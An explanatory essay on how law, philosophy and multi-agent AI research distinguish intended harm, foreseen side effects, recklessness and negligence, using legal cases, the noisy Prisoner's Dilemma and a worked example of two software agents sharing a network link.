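# Foreseen side effects, recklessness and negligence: harms between accident and intent

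## Ends, means, side effects and mistakes

Foreseen side effects, recklessness and negligence fall between intended harm and pure accident. A harm is a foreseen side effect when an agent expects it, does not aim at it, and acts anyway. An agent is reckless when it knowingly runs a risk of harm, and negligent when it misses a risk it should have noticed. (An agent is anything that chooses actions based on its beliefs and desires, such as a person, a company or a piece of software.) Criminal lawyers grade these cases because liability and punishment depend on which one applies. Moral philosophers have argued for centuries about the boundary between harm used as a means and harm that is only a side effect.

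Researchers who build artificial agents have a more practical interest, because an agent harmed by another has to work out what the other is likely to do next and whether to retaliate, complain, or let it go. This became a real concern in 2026, when *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* examined cases in which testers had told Anthropic's model Claude that it was in a simulation while a misconfiguration left it on the open internet.

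### A neighbour with a drill

Suppose Nora lives in a flat with thin walls. At seven in the morning she drills a hole to put up a shelf, and the noise wakes the baby next door. The shelf is her *end*, what she wants. The hole is a *means*, because she makes it in order to put up the shelf. The noise is a *side effect*, a result of her action that doesn't help her put up the shelf. *Foresight* is separate from these, and is what she expects to happen when she starts drilling. She may be certain that she will wake the baby, think it possible, or not think of it at all.

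If Nora had a different plan, she could make the same noise and wake the baby as a means or an end. If she wants the family to move out and drills at seven to wear them down, waking the baby is a means. If she simply enjoys the thought of their bad morning, waking the baby is an end.

A rough test can tell these Noras apart. *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, 2018) starts from the idea that an agent intends an outcome if it would have acted differently had the act made no difference to that outcome. If the wall were perfectly soundproof, the Nora who wants a shelf would still drill, but the Nora who wants the neighbours gone would not. In the paper's own example, Louis wants to kill his cousin Rufus, who stands between him and an inheritance, so he plants a bomb at the table where Rufus is about to have lunch with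 Sibella. Louis would have planted it even if it could not harm Sibella, so he intends Rufus's death but not hers. However, if Louis wanted both of them dead, and either death was reason enough to plant the bomb, the test would give the absurd result that he intended neither. The paper's full definition is designed to avoid this problem.

A person can use a harm as a means without liking it. A dentist who probes a jaw and asks where it hurts needs the patient's pain to find the bad tooth, but may be sorry to cause it. This example comes from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect*, an entry on the principle that a harm that would be wrong as a means or an end may be permissible as a proportionate side effect.

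In all of these versions Nora did what she had decided to do. In a *slip*, a person does something other than what they chose to do. Nora might decide to wait until nine, then catch the trigger with her finger while moving the drill. The UK's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), gives pressing the wrong button as an example. It separates slips from mistakes, where people do the wrong thing believing it to be right, as Nora would if she drilled thinking the flat next door was empty. It also recognises violations, where people deliberately break a rule, rarely out of malice and usually to get a job done efficiently. Nora would commit a violation if she drilled before nine because she had a train to catch, knowing that the building doesn't allow it.

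HSE distinguishes slips, mistakes and violations because they have different remedies. Training cannot eliminate slips, though better design makes them rarer. Training on good procedures is the key to avoiding mistakes. For violations, managers can redesign the task, get better at detecting breaches, or explain why the rule exists. Safety managers need a separate category for violations because they are neither sabotage nor accidents.

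Criminal lawyers classify harms by the actor's attitude to them. The *Model Penal Code*, the American Law Institute's template for criminal statutes, lists four grades: purpose (the actor is trying to cause the harm), knowledge (the actor is practically certain of the harm but does not aim at it), recklessness (the actor is aware of a substantial and unjustifiable risk of harm and takes it) and negligence (the actor is unaware of such a risk but should have noticed it). Pure accident falls below all four and covers harm that nobody could have been expected to foresee, as well as slips in carrying out a harmless plan.

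### Modelling another agent

The parent next door can hear only the noise and has to infer something about Nora from it. Artificial intelligence researchers call what the parent is building an *opponent model*, meaning a working model of what another agent believes, wants and will do. Albrecht and Stone (2017) explain in *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents*, a survey of the field, that the name is left over from chess and other competitive games, and that the other agent need not be hostile. They describe a model as a function that takes some part of the interaction history and returns a prediction about the other agent, such as its next action or its current goal.

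One common way of building such a model begins with a list of *types*, each a complete specification of how an agent of that sort behaves. The modelling agent gives every type a prior probability before it has seen anything. Each time it observes an action, it shifts probability towards the types that made the action likely, using Bayes' rule:

P(type | action) = P(action | type) × P(type) ÷ (the sum of the same product over every type on the list)

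If the list includes the true type or one close to it, the modelling agent's beliefs often settle on that type after a few observations. A type missing from the list has a probability of zero, which no evidence can raise, so the agent has a problem if the list includes nothing similar. How similar a type must be depends on the task. Albrecht and Stone describe an experiment on a simulated pursuit game in which an agent could do well without knowing the true types, as long as it knew sufficiently similar ones.

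The *binary hypothesis* is the simplest useful explanation of a harm. Either the other agent wanted it, or something went wrong. Much of the work on this hypothesis uses a noisy version of the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which two players repeatedly choose to cooperate or defect. With the usual payoffs, each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and the other player gets 0. In the noisy version, a player's move sometimes comes out as the opposite of the one it chose, and the other player cannot see that this slip has happened.

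Au and Nau (2006), in *Is it Accidental or Intentional?*, describe a program for this game that learns which rules the other player seems to follow without exception and flags any departure from them. It waits a few rounds rather than retaliating at once, then treats the departure as noise if it stops, or updates its model of the other player if it persists. They entered nine versions in a 2005 tournament of 165 programs with a noise level of 10%. All nine finished in the top 25, and the best came third, behind two programs that had teams of other entries giving them points.

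Their motivation was a British officer's story from the trenches. A salvo had landed, harming nobody, and the British were swearing at the German infantry opposite when a German climbed onto his parapet, shouted an apology and blamed the Prussian artillery. Au and Nau call the salvo an accident that the German infantry "did not expect nor desire". There are two denials in that phrase, and the binary hypothesis runs them together. The infantry might have known that the guns were about to fire, wished that they would not, and failed to shout a warning. In that case they would have expected the harm without desiring it, and a British observer with two boxes would have had to file this under attack or under accident. (The gunners, presumably, fired on purpose.)

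Twenty years later Mahadew and Shock (2026), in *Intention Inference Under Execution Noise*, put the choice in so many words: "deliberate hostility, or unintended error?" Their agent tracks the probability that its partner meant to cooperate. Call that probability p before the partner's move, and let ε be the chance that noise flips a move. After one observed defection, Bayes' rule gives

P(meant to cooperate | defected) = pε ÷ (pε + (1 − p)(1 − ε))

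which is above one half exactly when p is above 1 − ε. With 10% noise, an agent that was 95% sure of its partner's intentions still gives 68% to a slip. One that was 80% sure gives it only 31%. So the same defection looks like a blunder from a trusted partner and like an attack from a doubtful one.

An agent can do better by considering that its partner may have intended a different move from the one that occurred. Mahadew and Shock compared an agent that does this with one that records only the actual moves, and so cannot recognise that a partner meant to cooperate. Against tit-for-tat, a strategy that copies the other player's last move, the intention-tracking agent kept an advantage until noise reached 25%, where the two agents' results converged. When two intention-tracking agents played each other, they did better than the simpler agents at 5% noise, but between 10% and 15% mutual cooperation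 fell to a quarter of rounds because each agent treated the other's retaliation as evidence of hostility.

Mahadew and Shock think a finer list of hypotheses would not have helped in this game, since rational play pushes both players towards steady cooperation or steady defection anyway. They also worked out a version with intermediate hypotheses about how often the partner had meant to cooperate. It changed the number of defections the agent would forgive by at most one, and only where cooperation had already collapsed. That is a decent defence of the binary hypothesis for the Prisoner's Dilemma. But the extra hypotheses still cover only cooperative and hostile intentions, and "hostile" includes a wide range of motives. When a player defects against a cooperator, the player gains 2 and the partner loses 3. A player who wants the gain and gives no thought to the partner's loss makes the same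 move as one who wants the partner to lose.

### How much one agent cares about another

Psychologists express that difference as a number. In *An accurate and efficient measure of welfare tradeoff ratios*, Qi, Vul and Powell (2025) write a person's utility as their own welfare plus λ, the *welfare weight*, times the other person's welfare. At 1, the person counts the other's gains and losses like their own. At 0, they are indifferent to them, and below 0 they are spiteful and would give something up to see the other worse off. People seem to judge each other on the same scale. According to *Why Motive Matters*, an article on how people appraise criminal aims, we judge a decision that affects someone by whether the decider put enough weight on that person's welfare.

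Apply this to a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma against a cooperator. Defecting is worth 5 to the player, since the partner gets nothing, and cooperating is worth 3 + 3λ. Anyone with a λ below two thirds defects. That includes people who care about the partner a fair amount, people who do not care at all, and people who are out to hurt. (Repeated play complicates the sum, because a defection today affects what the partner does tomorrow.)

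Caring about someone is also separate from predicting them. Albarracin, Pae and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Modeling in Active Inference Agents for Perspective-Taking and Alignment*, simulated agents with an adjustable weight on the partner's outcomes. Agents with a weight of zero mostly defected, and giving them the ability to learn about the partner made them no more cooperative to speak of. In the same framework an agent can treat its partner's weight as a hidden quantity and estimate it by Bayesian updating as play goes on. (Their λ is a share running from 0 to 1, so that one half means equal concern, which is 1 on the scale of Qi and colleagues.)

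A single choice reveals very little about λ. Qi and colleagues point out that if you refuse someone your coat on a cold night, you may value your own warmth slightly more than theirs, or you may want them to be cold. A choice between $5 for yourself and $10 for the other person shows only whether your λ is above or below one half. They calculate that if λ could lie anywhere between −2 and 3, it would take 49 such choices to estimate it to within 0.1.

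### Two agents on one link

Suppose two software agents, A and B, sometimes share a network link. A can run a job fast or slow. Running it fast floods the link, and if B is using the link at the time, B has an outage.

| A's choice | A's payoff | B's payoff if B is on the link | B's payoff if B is off the link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast job | 10 | −30 | 0 |
| Slow job | 7 | 0 | 0 |

A picks the option that gives the higher total of its own payoff plus λ times B's payoff. When A does not know whether B is on the link, its choice also depends on how likely it thinks B is to be there.

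One afternoon A's fast job runs and B loses its connection. Any of the following could have happened.

- A ran the fast job because it wanted B cut off, so the outage was a goal.
- A could see that B was on the link and wanted the extra 3, so the outage was a known price.
- A knew that B was on the link some afternoons and ran the job without checking, so the outage was a gamble that went badly for B.
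- A never considered that anyone else might be on the link, although the schedule was there for it to read, so the outage was an oversight.
- A chose the slow job and a fault in the launcher started the fast one, so the outage was a slip.

With these payoffs, A gains nothing from the outage, so A can want it for its own sake only if λ is negative. A could want it as a means only if A benefited from B's absence, for example by having a clear link for its next job, and that benefit would have to be added to the payoffs.

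In all five cases, B loses 30 and sees the same dead connection. If B's opponent model has only two categories, attack and accident, the goal and the slip clearly fit, but the other three cases do not. Suppose A accepted the outage as a known side effect of the fast job. If B calls that an attack, it will expect A to cut it off even when the fast job is worth no more to A than the slow one, but an A that is indifferent to B's loss has no reason to do so. If B calls it an accident, it will expect the outage to be rare, but A will cause it again whenever its calculation favors the fast job.

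Estimating λ directly, without a list of types, also isn't enough for B to tell these harms apart. A foreseen side effect, a reckless harm and a negligent harm can all come from an A with the same λ, because they differ in what A believed about the link between the act and the harm. To tell negligence from pure accident, B also needs to know what A should have believed, which is not a fact about A's mind. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner give the example of a lazy doctor who believes a drug is safe because he has not read the warnings. They judge him by the probabilities he would have assigned if he had read them.

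But extra hypotheses don't help B if it can't tell them apart. Each one needs a prior and enough evidence to distinguish it from similar hypotheses, and B may have neither. Current language models may struggle to gather that evidence themselves. *Beyond Successful Play* (2026), a study of how they model opponents, found it easier to show that they use information about an opponent when someone supplies it than that they infer it from the interaction. Which of these differences, then, does B need to represent to predict A and respond well?

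## Purpose and knowledge: aiming at a harm and being certain of it

Suppose A, the agent on the shared link, can see that B is connected and runs the fast job anyway. A may want B offline, or it may only want the extra 3, but in both cases it knows the outage will happen. Criminal lawyers carefully distinguish these two states of mind, but usually treat them alike for the most serious crimes.

### The American definitions

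One act can involve both purpose and knowledge, the top two grades of culpability in the *Model Penal Code*. In an example from LawShelf's teaching page *Model Penal Code's Mens Rea*, Wilma puts a bomb on the plane taking her ex-husband and his new wife on honeymoon. She kills the couple purposely. She feels bad about the other ninety-eight people on board but knows they will die, so she kills them knowingly.

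The code's exact definitions differ for conduct, circumstances and results.

| | Purposely | Knowingly |
|---|---|---|
| Conduct | It is the person's conscious object to act in that way | The person is aware of acting in that way |
| Circumstances | The person is aware of them, or believes or hopes that they exist | The person is aware that they exist, or that they very probably do |
| Results | It is the person's conscious object to cause them | The person is aware that the conduct is practically certain to cause them |

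Circumstances need their own definition because the person's act does not bring them about. Someone who buys a stolen bicycle cannot make it his object that the bicycle be stolen, since the thief has already seen to that. He can only know it, believe it or hope it. Results are still in the future when the person acts, so the most he can have is a confident prediction. (The "very probably" for circumstances matters mainly for people who avoid finding out, which lawyers call wilful blindness.)

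Asking about each part of a crime separately is called *element analysis*. Simons (2022), in *Should the Model Penal Code's Mens Rea Provisions Be Amended?*, gives an example of what can go wrong without it. In a Massachusetts murder trial of a nanny accused of violently shaking a baby, the judge told the jury to ask whether a reasonable person, in the circumstances known to the nanny, would have known that her intentional act created a substantial risk of death. This required only ordinary negligence about the risk of death, which matters most. The words "intentional" and "known" make the test look more demanding, but they apply only to the act and the circumstances. Taken literally, the instruction would make a new driver guilty of murder for intentionally changing lanes on a road they know is busy and causing a fatal crash by failing to check the blind spot.

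Simons also criticizes the code's wording. Read literally, "hopes" would cover someone who wishes that an unlawful circumstance existed but feels sure that it doesn't, though Simons found no reported case that relied on hope alone. The drafters also never explained how certain "practically certain" is. It could mean close to 100%, or 80% might be enough. Ohio's legislators chose a lower standard, "probably", which apparently means anything over one half.

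### Direct and oblique intent in England

English lawyers use one word, intention, for both states of mind. *Direct intent* is purpose. *Oblique intent* covers a side effect that the person foresees as virtually certain, and Ashton notes in *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms* (2021) that it is roughly equivalent to knowledge in the American code.

English judges took almost forty years to settle how sure the person has to be. Lord Steyn reviews the history in *Regina v. Woollin* (1998), a decision of the House of Lords, then the country's highest court. In a 1961 case, a driver had pulled away with a policeman clinging to his car, and the Lords ruled that this was murder because he foresaw death or serious injury as likely. In 1975 they upheld, by three to two, the murder conviction of a woman who had burned down her rival's house and killed the rival's children. The three judges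 in the majority each gave a different test: high probability, probability and serious risk. In the 1980s the courts moved much closer to requiring certainty.

Woollin had lost his temper and thrown his three-month-old son onto a hard surface, fracturing the boy's skull and killing him. Prosecutors accepted that he had not wanted to kill or seriously injure the child. The trial judge told the jury they could convict him of murder if he had realised there was a "substantial risk" of serious injury. The Lords held that this blurred the line between intention and recklessness, and replaced the murder conviction with one for manslaughter.

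*A New Homicide Act for England and Wales?* (2005), a consultation paper from the Law Commission, which recommends law reform to the government, sets out the approved jury direction on intention. Jurors may not find intention unless they are sure that death or serious injury was "a virtual certainty (barring some unforeseen intervention)" and that the defendant appreciated this. Lord Steyn accepted that a terrorist might escape a murder conviction under this test if his bomb killed a member of the bomb disposal team, because he might not have foreseen the death as virtually certain. He did not think this a serious problem, because manslaughter can also carry a life sentence.

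There is some doubt about whether jurors who are sure of both things must find intention. Lord Steyn wrote that "a result foreseen as virtually certain is an intended result", which sounds like a definition. But the direction itself only sets out when jurors *may* find intention, and in 2003 the Court of Appeal declined to treat it as a rule that they must. The Law Commission calls the freedom this kind of direction leaves jurors "moral elbow-room".

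### Hard cases

The standard example of oblique intent is a man who puts a bomb on an aircraft to claim the insurance on its cargo. He gains nothing from the deaths of the people on board, but he is certain that they will die if the bomb goes off. The Law Commission borrows a German textbook case in which the killer also regrets the death. A farmer sets fire to his farm for the insurance, knowing that his paralysed grandmother is upstairs. He is fond of her and sorry that she will die. He still kills her knowingly, because knowledge is compatible with wishing that the harm would not happen.

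Now suppose that the insurance bomber uses a type of bomb that fails half the time. He is no longer certain that anyone will die, so he falls outside the Woollin direction and, on a plain reading, outside the American definition of knowledge as well. Yet the Law Commission reports that everyone seems to agree that he intends the deaths. Its solution was to make the certainty conditional on the success of his plan. In terms of what the agent believes, the two tests are:

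Woollin: P(harm | act) ≈ 1

Conditional version: P(harm | act, and the agent's purpose succeeds) ≈ 1

With the unreliable bomb, the probability of death is 0.5 given the act, but close to 1 given that the bomb destroys the cargo.

The Commission's 1993 draft bill used the conditional test without the simpler one. This left a gap, because the conditional test required the defendant to have some other purpose, and Woollin had none beyond venting his anger. The 2005 proposal therefore included both tests. A person would intend a result if he acted in order to bring it about, if he knew that it was virtually certain, or if he knew that it would be virtually certain should he succeed in some other purpose. The government decided not to implement the recommendations on homicide offences that followed in 2006, according to the Law Commission's *Homicide Offences Summary of the Consultation Paper*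 (2026).

The conditional test seems right about the bomber. An unreliable bomb makes the crew safer, but the bomber deserves no credit for that, since he is just as ready to have them die if his plan works.

In law, a person can act with the purpose of causing a harm however unlikely that harm is. Ashton discusses an assassin who shoots from so far away that he expects to miss. If he hits his target, he has killed on purpose, since otherwise people could attempt long shots with impunity. A robber who plans to shoot the clerk only if she resists may expect never to fire, but under the *Model Penal Code* a conditional purpose like this generally counts too. Someone can therefore act purposely without being practically certain of anything, which is awkward for a code that ranks purpose above knowledge. To fix this, the drafters added a rule that proof of purpose always satisfies a requirement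 of knowledge.

Purpose also does not require liking the result, as with the dentist who probes a sore jaw. A patient who has a tooth pulled may dread the extraction, but he intends it directly because it is what he came for. The pain is a side effect, though he is sure it will happen. Good motives make no difference. An English court held in 1960 that a man who bribed a mayor to expose corruption had still intended to corrupt a public official, because the corruption was his means of exposing it.

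The most troublesome example comes from Lord Goff, an English judge. A father is trapped with his two small daughters in the attic of a burning house. They will burn if they stay, so he throws one girl down to the crowd and jumps with the other in his arms. The girl he threw dies. If he knew that the fall was virtually certain to kill her, he meets both conditions of the Woollin direction, although he was trying to save her life. The Law Commission also mentions a real oil rig worker who survived jumping from a burning rig. He had learned in training that, from that height, the sea would be like concrete, but nobody would say that he intended to die.

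The conditional test alone gives the right answer about the father, because the girl lives if his plan succeeds. But the Commission's 2005 definition also covers results that are virtually certain whether or not the plan succeeds, so it needed a proviso that nobody intends a result that it was his specific purpose to avoid. J. C. Smith, the criminal lawyer whose criticisms prompted much of this redrafting, had suggested that the best answer might be that such a killing is murder unless there is a very good reason why not, and that necessity is the reason here.

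Smith's approach has an advantage over the proviso. An intention to cause serious injury is enough for murder in England. A father who expects his daughter to break both legs and live accepts the broken legs rather than trying to avoid them. If she then dies, it is hard to see how the proviso would help him, whereas a defence of necessity would.

### Is knowing harm as bad as purposeful harm?

The English criminal lawyer Glanville Williams argued that when someone foresees a result as certain, it is "the same as if it were desired or intended".

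1. An agent who is certain that an act will cause a harm chooses, by acting, a world with that harm in it.
2. The agent could have chosen a world without the harm by not acting, but preferred what it stood to gain.
3. An agent who causes the same harm on purpose, for the same gain, makes the same choice between the same two worlds.
4. How much blame a harmful choice deserves depends on how little weight the agent gave to the victim's interests.
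5. The two choices show the same disregard for the victim, so they deserve the same blame.

One objection is that the knowing agent would take a harmless route if it worked as well. The farmer would gladly carry his grandmother outside first if he could do so without giving the fraud away. This suggests he gives her life some weight and that he differs from someone who sets out to kill.

But many people who set out to kill would take the harmless route too. In another of the German examples, a man shoots his wife for her life insurance. He kills her purposely, because her death is his means of getting the money, but he would have no reason to shoot if the insurer would pay out while she was alive. The farmer and the husband would both take an equally good harmless route, so this willingness doesn't distinguish them from each other, though it does distinguish them from someone who wants a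 death for its own sake.

The shared link gives the same answer in numbers. With the original payoffs, an A that knows B is on the link prefers the fast job when

10 − 30λ > 7, that is, when λ < 0.1

If the fast job itself were worth only 7 to A, and the other 3 came from having B out of the way, the outage would be a means, but the sum would be the same. In both stories, an A with a λ of 0.05 would cause the outage, but would switch to a harmless option worth 10, or even 9. Only an A that wants the outage for its own sake would turn down a harmless option worth 10. So the objection is a good reason not to treat knowledge like spite, but not a reason to treat it more leniently than harm as a means.

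A better objection is that the two men would react differently if their victims survived. If a neighbour rescues the grandmother, the farmer still gets his money and is relieved, but if the wife survives, the husband's plan has failed and he has a reason to try again. He is committed to her death in a way that the farmer is not committed to his grandmother's. This difference matters a great deal for predicting what each man will do. Whether it makes the husband more blameworthy depends on whether blame is only about the weight he gave to his victim, or also about what he set out to do.

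The legal philosopher John Finnis thinks that intention covers only the ends and means in a person's chosen plan, which would mean that the farmer's killing was not intended. But as the Law Commission explains, Finnis would define murder to include both killing with intent and doing something that one is sure will kill, without lawful justification or excuse. Finnis and Williams disagree about what the farmer intended, but both would allow a jury to convict him of murder.

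### Murder, attempt and complicity

The law of murder mostly follows this result. The American code makes it murder to kill purposely or knowingly, and English jurors may find the intention for murder from foresight alone. The Law Commission now proposes to split murder in two, but the split depends on which harm the killer intended. Killing with intent to kill would be first-degree murder, with a mandatory life sentence, and killing with intent to cause serious injury would be second-degree murder, with a maximum sentence of life. The final report is due in 2028, according to the Law Commission's *Law of homicide* (2026).

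Purpose matters more when the harm never happens or when somebody else causes it. To be guilty of an *attempt*, a person must generally intend to commit the crime. In a 1976 case that Ashton quotes, an English judge described this intent as a decision to bring the offence about as far as the person can, whether or not he desires the result. Someone who shoots into a busy shop without caring whom he hits commits a very serious crime if a customer dies, but if everyone survives, he has not attempted murder, because he was not trying to kill anyone. The Law Commission (2026) would require an intention to kill for attempted first-degree murder.

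Knowledge is sometimes enough even for an attempt. Under the American code, a person can be guilty of attempted murder if he believes that what he has done will cause a death without further action from him. If airport staff found the insurance bomber's bomb before take-off, and he had believed it was sure to explode, he would be guilty of attempting to murder the people on board. Some American states require purpose.

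The requirement of purpose makes the most difference in *complicity*, which means helping or encouraging someone else's crime. The American code requires an accomplice to have the purpose of promoting or facilitating the offence. Suppose a shopkeeper sells a can of petrol to a customer who has said he will burn down a barn. The shopkeeper is practically certain of the fire, but he is not an accomplice unless he is trying to help cause it. In England, the Supreme Court held in 2016 that foreseeing a partner's crime is evidence of an intention to assist or encourage it, but cannot replace that intention.

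This leniency towards the shopkeeper may be consistent with the view that knowing harm is as bad as purposeful harm. The argument for equal blame applies only if the agent could have prevented the harm, and the shopkeeper may not be able to. If he refuses to sell the petrol, the customer can buy it down the road.

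## Recklessness and negligence: running a known risk and missing one

On most afternoons A cannot see whether B is on the link, so it may cause an outage recklessly, by taking a risk it knows about, or negligently, by never thinking of other users. A is not certain of the outage in either case, so recklessness and negligence both rank below knowledge as grades of fault. Lawyers and philosophers disagree about them far more than they do about the insurance bomber, and some think that the negligent A has done nothing blameworthy.

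### What counts as a reckless risk

In the *Model Penal Code*, recklessness and negligence differ only in whether the person is aware of the substantial and unjustifiable risk. Both require a gross deviation from how a law-abiding or reasonable person would have behaved in the same situation.

The risk has to be unjustifiable as well as substantial. For example, a surgeon is not reckless to perform an operation with a 30% chance of killing the patient if the patient will certainly die without it. The gross deviation requirement keeps everyday carelessness out of the criminal courts. A driver who glances at the radio and bumps the car in front will probably have to pay for the repair under civil law, where an ordinary lapse of care is enough for liability.

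If a legislature defines a crime without naming a state of mind, the code requires at least recklessness. Simons calls this a bold choice, because it ties criminal liability to a conscious decision to do wrong. Many of the states that followed the code did not go as far. By the count he cites, eleven made recklessness the default and six chose negligence, while many others have no default.

The code does not define how large a "substantial" risk is. It might be a fixed threshold, say 5%, or it might depend on how bad the harm would be and how poor the reason for risking it. In 2000, Colorado's supreme court took account of the size of the harm in the case of a skier who had sped down a slope out of control and killed someone. The judges pointed out that firing a revolver loaded with one bullet at someone's head is a substantial risk, though the odds of death may be only one in six. A fixed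 threshold could also clear a man of recklessness when he fires into the air to frighten someone, because he may be aware of only a tiny risk of killing anyone, even though he has no good reason to take it. Simons suggests dropping the word "substantial" and leaving juries to decide whether the risk was justified.

Awareness of a risk is harder to determine than the definitions suggest. In a 1975 New York case, the defendant believed he could stop people's heartbeats and so stab them without hurting them. He killed someone by driving three knives and a hatchet into the victim's chest. The state's highest court held that the jury should have been allowed to consider negligent homicide, since he might not have perceived the risk. By contrast, a Texas court upheld a reckless manslaughter conviction for a defendant who had drawn a loaded gun in a quick-draw game. The court did not seem to consider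 it important whether he had thought the danger was minimal.

Simons points out that people like this don't fit the usual contrast between awareness and inadvertence, because they thought about the danger but misjudged its probability. He also asks what to do about someone who knew of a risk but had forgotten it or was distracted when the harm happened.

He criticizes the definition of negligence because it covers only failures to notice a risk. An unskilled surgeon may know that an unsteady hand is dangerous. Her fault is that she operates badly, and more awareness would not correct that.

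### How much care is enough

The best-known test of reasonable care comes from an American civil case of 1947, *United States v. Carroll Towing*. A barge had broken loose in New York harbour and sunk with its cargo, while the man who should have been minding it was ashore for 21 hours. Judge Learned Hand compared the burden of taking precautions with the probability of the accident and the loss it would cause. Under the *Hand formula*, a person who fails to take a precaution is negligent if

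burden < probability × loss

Suppose A thinks there is a 0.3 chance that B is on the link. A loses 3 by running the slow job, and B's expected loss from the fast job is 0.3 × 30 = 9. Since 3 is less than 9, A should run the slow job. If the chance were below 0.1, B's expected loss would be less than 3 and the fast job would be reasonable, even though B would occasionally lose its connection.

The slow job may not be the only precaution. If A can check the link before it starts, it needs the slow job only when B is there. A then gives up 0.9 on average, plus whatever the check itself takes. Someone who skips an easy check may be more plainly careless than someone who declines a burdensome safeguard.

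The probability in the formula is the one a reckless A had in mind, or the one a negligent A would have had in mind if it had read the schedule.

The formula counts B's losses as heavily as A's, so it describes what an agent with a λ of 1 would do. A itself runs the fast job when 10 − 30pλ > 7, where p is the probability it gives to B's being on the link. This simplifies to

λ < 3 ÷ 30p

The right-hand side is the burden divided by the expected loss. When A knowingly takes a risk, this ratio is an upper limit on how much A can care about B.

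| A's probability that B is on the link | Expected loss to B | A runs the fast job if λ is below |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 0.1 |
| 0.3 | 9 | 0.33 |
| 0.1 | 3 | 1 |
| 0.05 | 1.5 | 2 |

An A that runs the fast job at a risk of 0.3 may still care about B a little. With a λ of 0.2, it would run the fast job at that risk but choose the slow one if it could see B on the link. But if A never thought of B, we can't infer anything about its λ from its choice, because an agent that expects nobody to lose anything will run the fast job whatever its λ.

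Criminal courts don't do these calculations, and failing the Hand formula is not enough to show a gross deviation. A jury would decide whether 3 against 9 is bad enough.

### Three English fires and a gas meter

English judges changed their minds twice about whether a person must be aware of a risk to be reckless. A *subjective* test depends on what the defendant foresaw, and an *objective* test on what a reasonable person would have foreseen.

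In *Cunningham* (1957), a man tore a gas meter off a cellar wall to steal the money in it. Gas seeped into the house next door and partly asphyxiated a woman in her bed. The trial judge told the jury that "maliciously" in the statute meant wickedly. The Court of Criminal Appeal quashed the conviction because the jury should have applied a subjective test, asking whether Cunningham foresaw that the gas might hurt someone and went ahead anyway.

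The House of Lords took a different view in *Caldwell* (1981). A man with a grudge against a hotel owner got drunk and set fire to the hotel with guests inside, and said it had not occurred to him that he might endanger anyone. Lord Diplock held that a person is reckless about damage if he creates an obvious risk of it and either recognises the risk and carries on, or gives it no thought. He did not consider either state of mind less blameworthy than the other. Glanville Williams wrote in *Recklessness Redefined* that *Caldwell* and a companion case, taken at face value, were a "slap-happy repudiation" of the concept lawyers had been carefully developing. When law reformers later defined a separate state of "heedlessness" for people who give no thought to an obvious risk, he objected in *The unresolved problem of recklessness* that this was *Caldwell* under a new name.

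The test soon produced a harsh result. In 1983 a court held that a fourteen-year-old girl with learning difficulties had been reckless when she set fire to a shed, because the danger would have been obvious to a reasonable adult, though it might not have been obvious to her even if she had thought about it. The definition also failed to cover someone who considered the risk and wrongly decided there was none, since that person had neither recognised the risk nor failed to think about it. *Mens rea*, a summary for law students, adds that the law gave property more protection than people, since the subjective test still applied to offences against the person.

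The Lords overruled *Caldwell* in 2003. Two boys aged eleven and twelve had lit newspapers behind a shop, thrown them under a bin and left. According to the case summary *R v G & R* (2003), they assumed the papers would burn themselves out, but the fire caused over £1 million of damage. The Law Gazette, in *Disclosure of information by prosecution*, reported that both sides at the trial accepted that neither boy had appreciated any risk of the fire spreading. Lord Bingham thought that someone who genuinely fails to see a risk may be stupid or unimaginative, but should not be convicted of a serious crime for that. A defendant is now reckless about a result only if he is aware of a risk that it will occur and taking that risk is unreasonable in the circumstances known to him. The risk need not be "substantial", and Simons proposes a similar rule for the American code.

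The boys' case is a good argument against judging children by an adult standard, but a weaker one for requiring awareness of the risk, because a court could ask whether an eleven-year-old with ordinary sense would have seen the danger. Crosby, a law lecturer at Teesside, argues for a test of recklessness that takes account of the defendant's capacity, without reviving the *Caldwell* direction.

In practice, the tests for recklessness and negligence are more similar than they look. As Ashton notes, the more obvious a risk was, the less likely a jury is to believe a defendant who says he didn't see it.

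### Accepting a death or trusting that it won't happen

German lawyers divide what Americans call recklessness into two categories. A person acts with *conditional intent*, or *dolus eventualis*, if he recognises that a harm is possible and accepts it for the sake of his goal, even if he would rather it didn't happen. He acts with *conscious negligence* if he recognises the possibility but seriously trusts that the harm won't happen. Conditional intent is enough for murder, which carries a life sentence, whereas negligent homicide carries a maximum of five years.

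In the classic case, from 1955, two men planned to rob an acquaintance. They considered strangling him unconscious with a leather strap but feared this might kill him, so they took a sandbag instead. The sandbag burst, so they used the strap, and he died. They had tried to avoid his death but then used a method they knew might cause it, and Germany's Federal Court of Justice held that they had accepted his death.

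A street race in Berlin was a much harder case. One night in February 2016, two men raced their cars down the Kurfürstendamm, one of the city's main shopping streets, and ran a series of red lights. One of them hit a jeep at about 160 km/h and killed its driver, a 69-year-old man who had a green light. In 2017 a Berlin court convicted both racers of murder.

The Federal Court of Justice overturned the convictions in 2018. The trial judges had found that the drivers accepted a possible death when they entered the crossing, but that by then they could no longer have prevented the crash. Intent formed that late cannot make the earlier driving murder. The federal judges also thought that the Berlin court had not considered the danger to the drivers themselves carefully enough. A driver usually expects to be hurt in a crash, which is a reason to think he trusted that one wouldn't happen.

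A second Berlin court convicted both men again after finding that the driver who hit the jeep had accepted the risk while he could still have braked. In 2020 the Federal Court of Justice upheld his murder conviction. The judges accepted that he might have seen little danger to himself in hitting another car side-on and still have been indifferent to the people in it. They overturned the other man's conviction because the trial court had not shown that the men shared a plan that included killing. He was later convicted of attempted murder.

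A life sentence therefore depended on whether the driver had accepted a death or trusted his luck, and he may not have known himself. In 1890 the German jurist Reinhard Frank proposed a test that sounds easier to apply, which is whether the person would still have acted if he had been certain of the harm. On the shared link, this test divides the agents that run the fast job when the probability that B is there is 0.3. An A with a λ below 0.1 would run the job even if it knew B was there, so it has accepted the outage. An A with a λ between 0.1 and 0.33 would not run the job if it knew that.

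Frank's test goes wrong when the harm would also ruin the agent's plan. In a well-known counterexample, a man at a fairground bets that he can shoot a glass ball out of a girl's hand without hurting her, and plans to slip away into the crowd if he misses. He would not fire if he were certain of hitting her, but only because he would lose the bet. The Berlin driver has the same excuse, since a racer who knew he would crash would expect to lose the race and wreck his car. To handle both cases, the test has to consider only the harm's effects on the victim, not on the agent.

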